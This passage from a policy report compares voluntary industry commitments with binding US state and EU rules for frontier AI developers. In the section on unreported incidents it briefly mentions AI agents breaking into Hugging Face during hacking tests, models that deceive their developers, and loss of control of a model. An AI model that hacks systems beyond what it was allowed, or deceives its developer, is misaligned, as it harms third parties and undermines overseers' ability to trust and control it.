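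King and Lenox suggested that a program like this can work as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. After an accident, a member can point to its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. An AI company could use its signature on the Accord in the same way.

The comparison with AI has limits. The study covered about 1,500 companies, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a laboratory that ignores its promises should be easier to notice. The first companies to join the White House commitments also later scored higher than the second group, so the AI commitments may not tend to attract the worst performers as the chemical program did. That comparison is weak, though, because the AI scores measure disclosure and the chemical scores measure pollution.

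The study was possible only because federal law required every large facility to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the program. AI has no comparable federal record of incidents, so if the Accord has no effect on safety, researchers may never be able to show it.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Self-regulation seems to have worked much better in nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators of American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits this system with a "surprising success" in transforming the industry's safety. The operators were hostages in the sense that a bad accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

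James Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists several reasons why it works. Chief executives take part personally. The inspectors focus only on safety, and they give each plant a numerical grade. The grades are confidential, which encourages frank criticism, but a poor one brings pressure from other operators and can affect what the company pays for insurance. Ellis is not a neutral source, but most of these features are easy to confirm.

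INPO was also backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the commission twice received INPO's assessment of an operator from INPO itself. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

His evidence is a detailed history, not a statistical test. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so he had no non-members to compare them with, and government rules changed over the same years. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* is much more critical of the relationship, arguing that the commission gave in to the industry and left it to regulate itself.

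AI laboratories, like the nuclear operators, are few and suffer for one another's accidents, but they compete more directly. A nuclear operator in those years usually sold electricity in its own territory at regulated prices, so it lost little by helping another plant. An AI laboratory that shares a safety method or delays a model may lose customers to its rivals. There is also no federal agency that can close a frontier laboratory because a private inspector gave it a bad grade. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would come closest to that power.

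### Legal pressure on self-policing

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied whether American industrial plants kept promises to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to keep them when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and significantly less likely when they had a poor compliance record. The paper concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

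The finding about poor compliers is a problem for the Accord, because voluntary promises seem to work worst with the companies that need them most. The finding may not fully apply to AI companies, since the plants were promising to obey laws that already bound them. AI companies often promise things that no law requires, which probably makes them even less likely to follow through.

Short and Toffel also found that plants followed through more often when they were closely observed and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. The White House Accord does reasonably well on the second point, since two large companies stayed out without any obvious punishment, but it provides little outside observation.

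Andrew King similarly writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective self-regulation programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. They also need clear and impartial checks on compliance.

### When does a promise pay?

A simple calculation shows why detection and pressure matter so much. Suppose a company cares only about money and has promised to delay a model if it fails a safety test. The model fails. Keeping the promise costs the company C. If it breaks the promise, there is a probability p that someone finds out, and the company then pays a penalty F. The expected cost of breaking the promise is p × F, so the company keeps it only if

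p × F > C, or equivalently F > C ÷ p.

If the delay costs $500 million and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 billion. A fine of $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act, would take almost seven years to reach that amount for a single violation.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to outweigh a $500 million delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | Over $10 billion |
| 20% | Over $2.5 billion |
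| 50% | Over $1 billion |
| 100% | Over $500 million |

Better detection can therefore substitute for a larger fine. If evaluators inside a company raised the chance of detection from 20 to 50 percent, the necessary penalty would fall by $1.5 billion.

Some evidence suggests that companies do behave this way. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that were certified as meeting international management standards. How closely these companies followed the standards depended partly on whether customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected.

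#### Penalties without a fine

Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no fine, but it can still be expensive. Suppose a company would lose $1 billion in business if the public found out. The scandal would also raise the chance of a new law by 10 percentage points, and that law would cost the company $6 billion, which adds an expected $600 million. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of breaking the commitment is 20 percent of $1.6 billion, or $320 million.

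Employees are more likely than the public to notice a broken promise. If there is a 60 percent chance that they find out, and resignations and protests would then cost $400 million, the expected cost rises by $240 million to $560 million, so the company delays the model.

Now suppose the President makes it clear that he will veto any new law. The promise and the chance of detection stay the same, but the threat of legislation disappears. The expected cost of breaking the promise falls to $440 million, so the company releases the model.

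The figures are invented, but each kind of pressure exists. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million political donation after employees protested, though the company has also fired safety staff, which may make others more cautious. Reputation is a weaker penalty when the public blames the whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the costs of a failure often fall on an industry collectively, so the company that broke its promise bears only a share of the damage. A new law would be a weak punishment for the same reason, since it would also bind the company's more careful rivals.

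#### Where the calculation misleads

The calculation leaves out the company's easiest option, which is to withdraw the promise. If changing its policy would cost the company $100 million in bad publicity, it will do that rather than keep the promise and accept a $500 million delay, or break it and face an expected loss of $560 million. The promise therefore binds the company only up to the cost of withdrawing it. Larger penalties for a breach wouldn't help, because the company would withdraw the promise before breaking it. Four leading laboratories weakened their pause pledges before anyone could catch them in a breach.

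The calculation also treats safety only as a cost. A delay can prevent an accident that would ruin the company, and customers or investors may reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay that no law required. A laboratory's leaders may also keep a promise because they believe in it, which would explain some of Anthropic's behavior better than any penalty.

Heavy penalties for broken promises can backfire by giving a company a reason to promise less, or to word its promises so loosely that nobody can prove a breach. The company may also stop keeping the records that would show one. This is a good argument for putting the most important duties in law, where the company doesn't choose the wording.

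### What voluntary commitments can do

Voluntary commitments can spread a practice quickly. Three companies had published safety frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit, and twelve had by late 2025. The summit probably contributed to this increase, although the largest companies might have written frameworks anyway and some were preparing for new laws.

Voluntary commitments can also produce information that a legislature would otherwise lack. Because Anthropic let METR's staff in, outsiders now have an estimate of how fast the company is improving its models. If the companies share what they learn, the first audits under the Accord could show what an AI audit costs, how long it takes and which records an auditor needs.

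Legislators can then borrow the text of voluntary commitments. Safety frameworks began as company documents, and California made them a legal requirement. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly rely on the frameworks to hold companies accountable, which makes the vagueness they found in them more serious.

### What they can't do

A voluntary commitment doesn't bind companies that haven't made it. Amazon and Microsoft can ignore the Accord, and so can a start-up that trains its first frontier model next year. A federal law would apply to all three, though it would do little about a Chinese laboratory with no American business.

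A voluntary arrangement also can't force a company to disclose something embarrassing. The scores for the White House promises depended on what companies chose to publish, and so do most outside judgments of newer promises. Companies have some reason to publish good news without being asked, so a duty to disclose matters mainly for bad news, which they are least likely to volunteer.

A voluntary commitment ends when the company decides to drop it, though it can formally survive a change of government. Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 commitments remained in place after the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order. Their survival meant little, however, because the White House had never set up a way to monitor them.

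### Do promises lead to laws or replace them?

Some people see voluntary commitments as a first step towards legislation, while others think companies make them to prevent it. The history of Responsible Care supports both views to some extent.

The association behind Responsible Care was set up in 1872, originally to protect chemical makers from harmful regulation. Basta, writing for a chemical industry magazine, mentions the argument that the program began as a defense against "an avalanche of regulation" after Bhopal. According to the National Academies, environmental groups feared that voluntary codes in general would replace or dilute ordinary regulation, while giving the public less say and relying on companies to audit themselves.

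But the program did become stricter, though the industry still wrote the rules. By 2002 the industry had added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to a spokesman responding to King and Lenox's criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The view that promises lead to laws fits AI policy in the states fairly well. California required frameworks after the leading companies had shown they could write them, which made it hard for those companies to call the requirement impossible. In Congress, though, the view fits poorly, because more than three years of federal promises have led mainly to further promises rather than legislation.

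Voluntary commitments most likely make it easier for Congress to write a mild law and to postpone a strict one. A legislator who wants to require companies to publish safety frameworks can say that companies already do this, but one who wants the government to approve each model has to explain why the existing promises aren't enough, and may have to wait for a disaster to prove it.

Voluntary commitments also become weaker when they replace legislation. If companies keep them partly because they fear a law, an agreement that persuades everyone no law is needed removes one of their reasons to comply.

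The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies create a body like INPO, though it thought such a fragmented industry would have to adapt the model. It also warned that self-regulation by businesses has a "highly checkered history", Petroleum News reports. The commission therefore wanted the new body to supplement government oversight, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, and it also proposed stronger regulation.

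## Which binding rules already reach frontier AI developers?

Frontier developers in the United States already have legal duties they can't withdraw from. Most come from California, whose frontier law took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois will add theirs from January 2027. Laws on deception, negligence and investor fraud that long predate frontier models also apply to AI companies.

### What California gave up after SB 1047

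California came close to having a much stricter law in 2024. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It would also have required them to get an independent audit every year from 2026. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, also lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new regulatory board.

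The vetoed bill would have required companies to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state attorney general could have held companies liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that owners of computing clusters would also have had to know who their customers were and be able to shut down computers that a customer was using to train an advanced model.

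Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill that covers only the largest models. That limit therefore can't have been his whole objection to SB 1047, and he probably minded what the bill required at least as much as which developers it covered.

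SB 53 kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the rules for computing clusters, the regulatory board and the liability for harm. An earlier draft would have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not require audits, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* points out.

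Other states have since adopted two of the lost provisions. New York and Illinois both have the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois also requires an annual audit.

### Five state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they put their heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the safety frameworks and model reports that California and New York require are identical. California's two newer laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate auditors instead.

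The table is based on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and on the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Largest penalty | Who enforces it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
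| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risk from internal use, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | SB 53's duties except whistleblower protection, with incident reports within 72 hours; a disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services handles filings | 1 January 2027 |
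| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same | SB 53's duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; a disclosure statement; an annual independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency handles filings | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| SB 813 (California) | Auditors who want the state to recognize them | Show expertise and independence; report every year | Loss of recognition | Government Operations Agency | 1 January 2027, with the state's criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
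| AB 1405 (California) | Anyone who sells a covered AI audit | Register, avoid conflicts of interest, sign each audit report | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Government Operations Agency | 1 January 2029 |

The first three laws place some duties on smaller developers, but their civil penalties apply only to large ones. Dunmore, the invented developer from the FRONTIER Act example, earned $400 million last year, so none of the three states would treat it as large. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. If it ignored these duties, a state would have to find some other law to punish it.

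New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which is much like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

New York's law is the easiest to strengthen because its new office can write rules without going back to the legislature each time. The law expressly allows the office to consider further reporting requirements. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

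Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The audit works much like the annual one in the FRONTIER Act, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials may not see much more than the public does, because the company can also redact what they see.

California's two auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, don't require developers to get audited. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of SB 813's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes that law as a voluntary framework. SB 813 does give developers a reason to hire an auditor. If someone later sues over harm, an audit that meets a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. AB 1405's ban on unregistered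 auditors takes effect a year after the Illinois audits begin.

### How a company's own framework becomes enforceable

Suppose Dunmore's revenue rises to $600 million, which makes it a large developer the following year. In its published framework, Dunmore promises that outside experts will spend 14 days checking whether each new model can help make a biological weapon. Then a rival announces a release, and Dunmore starts selling its own model after five days of testing.

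SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so Dunmore has broken the law even though SB 53 itself doesn't require 14 days of testing. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If Dunmore also claims in its report on the model that it followed the framework, that false statement is probably a second violation. New York could sue over the same conduct from 2027, and Illinois from 2028.

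As under the FRONTIER Act, Dunmore could have avoided the first violation by weakening its promise before the release, and the public might have learned of the change only after the model was on sale.

The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. In California, a developer that filed an incident report 30 days late would face a penalty of up to $1 million, or more if a court treated each day as a separate violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same delay would carry a penalty of up to $30 million.

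The rule against false statements may be more useful than one would expect from the fines, because it can also apply to voluntary promises. It covers a developer's statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company that signed the Accord announced that its auditor had found its biosecurity controls working, when the auditor had found the opposite. California could probably sue over the announcement, but it couldn't sue the company just for failing to hire an auditor under the Accord.

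### Incidents that nobody has to report

The three states share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, a condition the FRONTIER Act does not have. The other two categories, an actual catastrophe and a model that deceives its developer, match the FRONTIER Act's.

OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the year's best-known AI incident, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, because no reports suggest that anyone was hurt. California's best argument would be that the incident falls under the law's deception category. That category exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking. But the state would also have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

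This could matter in Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, the most prominent state enforcement action so far, which was filed in November and is only weeks old. If none of the 80 incidents he cites injured anyone, the duty to report incidents would help him little. He would have a better claim under SB 53 if he had evidence that OpenAI had broken its own framework or misled people about following it.

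California's emergency services office must start publishing anonymized annual summaries of incident reports on 1 January 2027. The definition of an incident is so narrow that the first count could easily be zero, which wouldn't show that the models are safe.

Employees may reveal some of what the incident reports miss. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks when they report activities by their company that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" from such a risk, even if nobody has been hurt yet. They can report internally, to the attorney general or to federal authorities. An employee who is punished for reporting can sue. Once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower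 law.

Connecticut adopted comparable protections, which took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### Deception, negligence and investor fraud

The FTC can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as deception, and it has enforced privacy policies this way for decades. Facebook settled FTC charges about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the settlement.

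AI safety promises are harder to enforce this way. The commission has to show that a promise would matter to customers, which is easier for a claim on a product page than for a pledge to the White House. It also can't usually fine a company for a first deception. Facebook's penalty came seven years after its settlement, and a frontier developer might train many generations of models in that time.

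On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. An inquiry lets the commission gather information, but it isn't an accusation and doesn't impose safety duties by itself.

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation. New York and Illinois don't allow private lawsuits under their frontier laws, but both leave existing rights alone, so a victim could still sue for negligence. A company that skipped a test it had promised to run in its published framework would have trouble persuading a jury that it had taken reasonable care, though the victim would still have to prove that skipping the test caused the harm.

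A separate bill would weaken that incentive. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to either publish a safety protocol and a transparency report or agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements.

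Securities law bans false or misleading statements to investors about facts that matter to them. It applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones, and it will matter more if OpenAI goes ahead with its plan to sell shares to the public. If a company's prospectus falsely claimed that outsiders test every model before release, investors who lost money when the truth came out could sue. But the law protects investors, not the public, so a company could honestly warn investors that its next model might cause a disaster and then release it.

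### Duties that come from Europe

American developers that sell in the European Union also have to follow its AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable new general-purpose models have had to test them, secure them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to European authorities. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

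Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

Americans benefit from Europe's testing requirements, because a company is unlikely to test a model for Europe and then sell an untested one in the United States. They benefit less from the incident reports, which go to regulators in Brussels.

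### What American law still leaves out

The next table groups the state duties by when they start.

| Duty or power | In force in December 2026 | Starts later |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California | New York in 2027, Illinois in 2028 |
| Publish a report on each new model | California | New York and Illinois in 2027 |
| Report critical incidents | California, within 15 days | New York and Illinois in 2027, within 72 hours |
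| Protect safety staff who report dangers | California and Connecticut | Illinois in 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement | No state | New York and Illinois in 2027 |
| Undergo an independent audit | No state | Illinois in 2028 |
| Meet a risk limit set by the government | No state | No state |
| Obey an official's order to stop a dangerous model | No state | No state |

The last two rows are the most serious gaps. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, so a company with a lax framework can comply with all three frontier laws. If its model then turned out to be dangerous, state officials' main recourse would be to seek fines afterwards. Federal law doesn't specifically authorize anyone to stop a frontier model either. A state could seek a court order under a general law, such as public nuisance law, but the case would be novel and slow in an emergency.

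Only Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited, so the country would have no mandatory audit if a court struck down its law or Congress overrode it. In July, the law firm Wilson Sonsini thought the audit requirement made Illinois's law more exposed to a federal challenge than California's or New York's, neither of which the federal government had challenged.

### Do state rules work as national ones?

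Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will sell the same models there and everywhere else. This is largely right for published documents and testing. People in Utah can read a framework that California requires, and a company has little reason to train a less carefully tested model for Utah. New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so a developer could avoid it only by giving up a huge market.

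The strictest state deadline will tend to become the national one. If a company realizes on 1 March 2027 that a critical incident has occurred, it has until 16 March to tell California but only until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois, so it will have to investigate quickly despite California's longer deadline.

The argument is weaker for confidential information. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to agencies in the three states, and all three states exempt these documents from public records laws. The agencies can share incident reports with the federal government but don't have to, so federal officials might never see a warning sent to New York. Utah's attorney general also can't sue a developer for breaking California's law.

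California and New York could let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule were at least as strict. They can accept a federal guidance document as well as a statute. A company that chose the federal standard and then failed to meet it would break state law, so a federal guideline with no penalty of its own could become enforceable in state court. The reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is building might eventually qualify if it is strict enough. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required equivalent independent audits.
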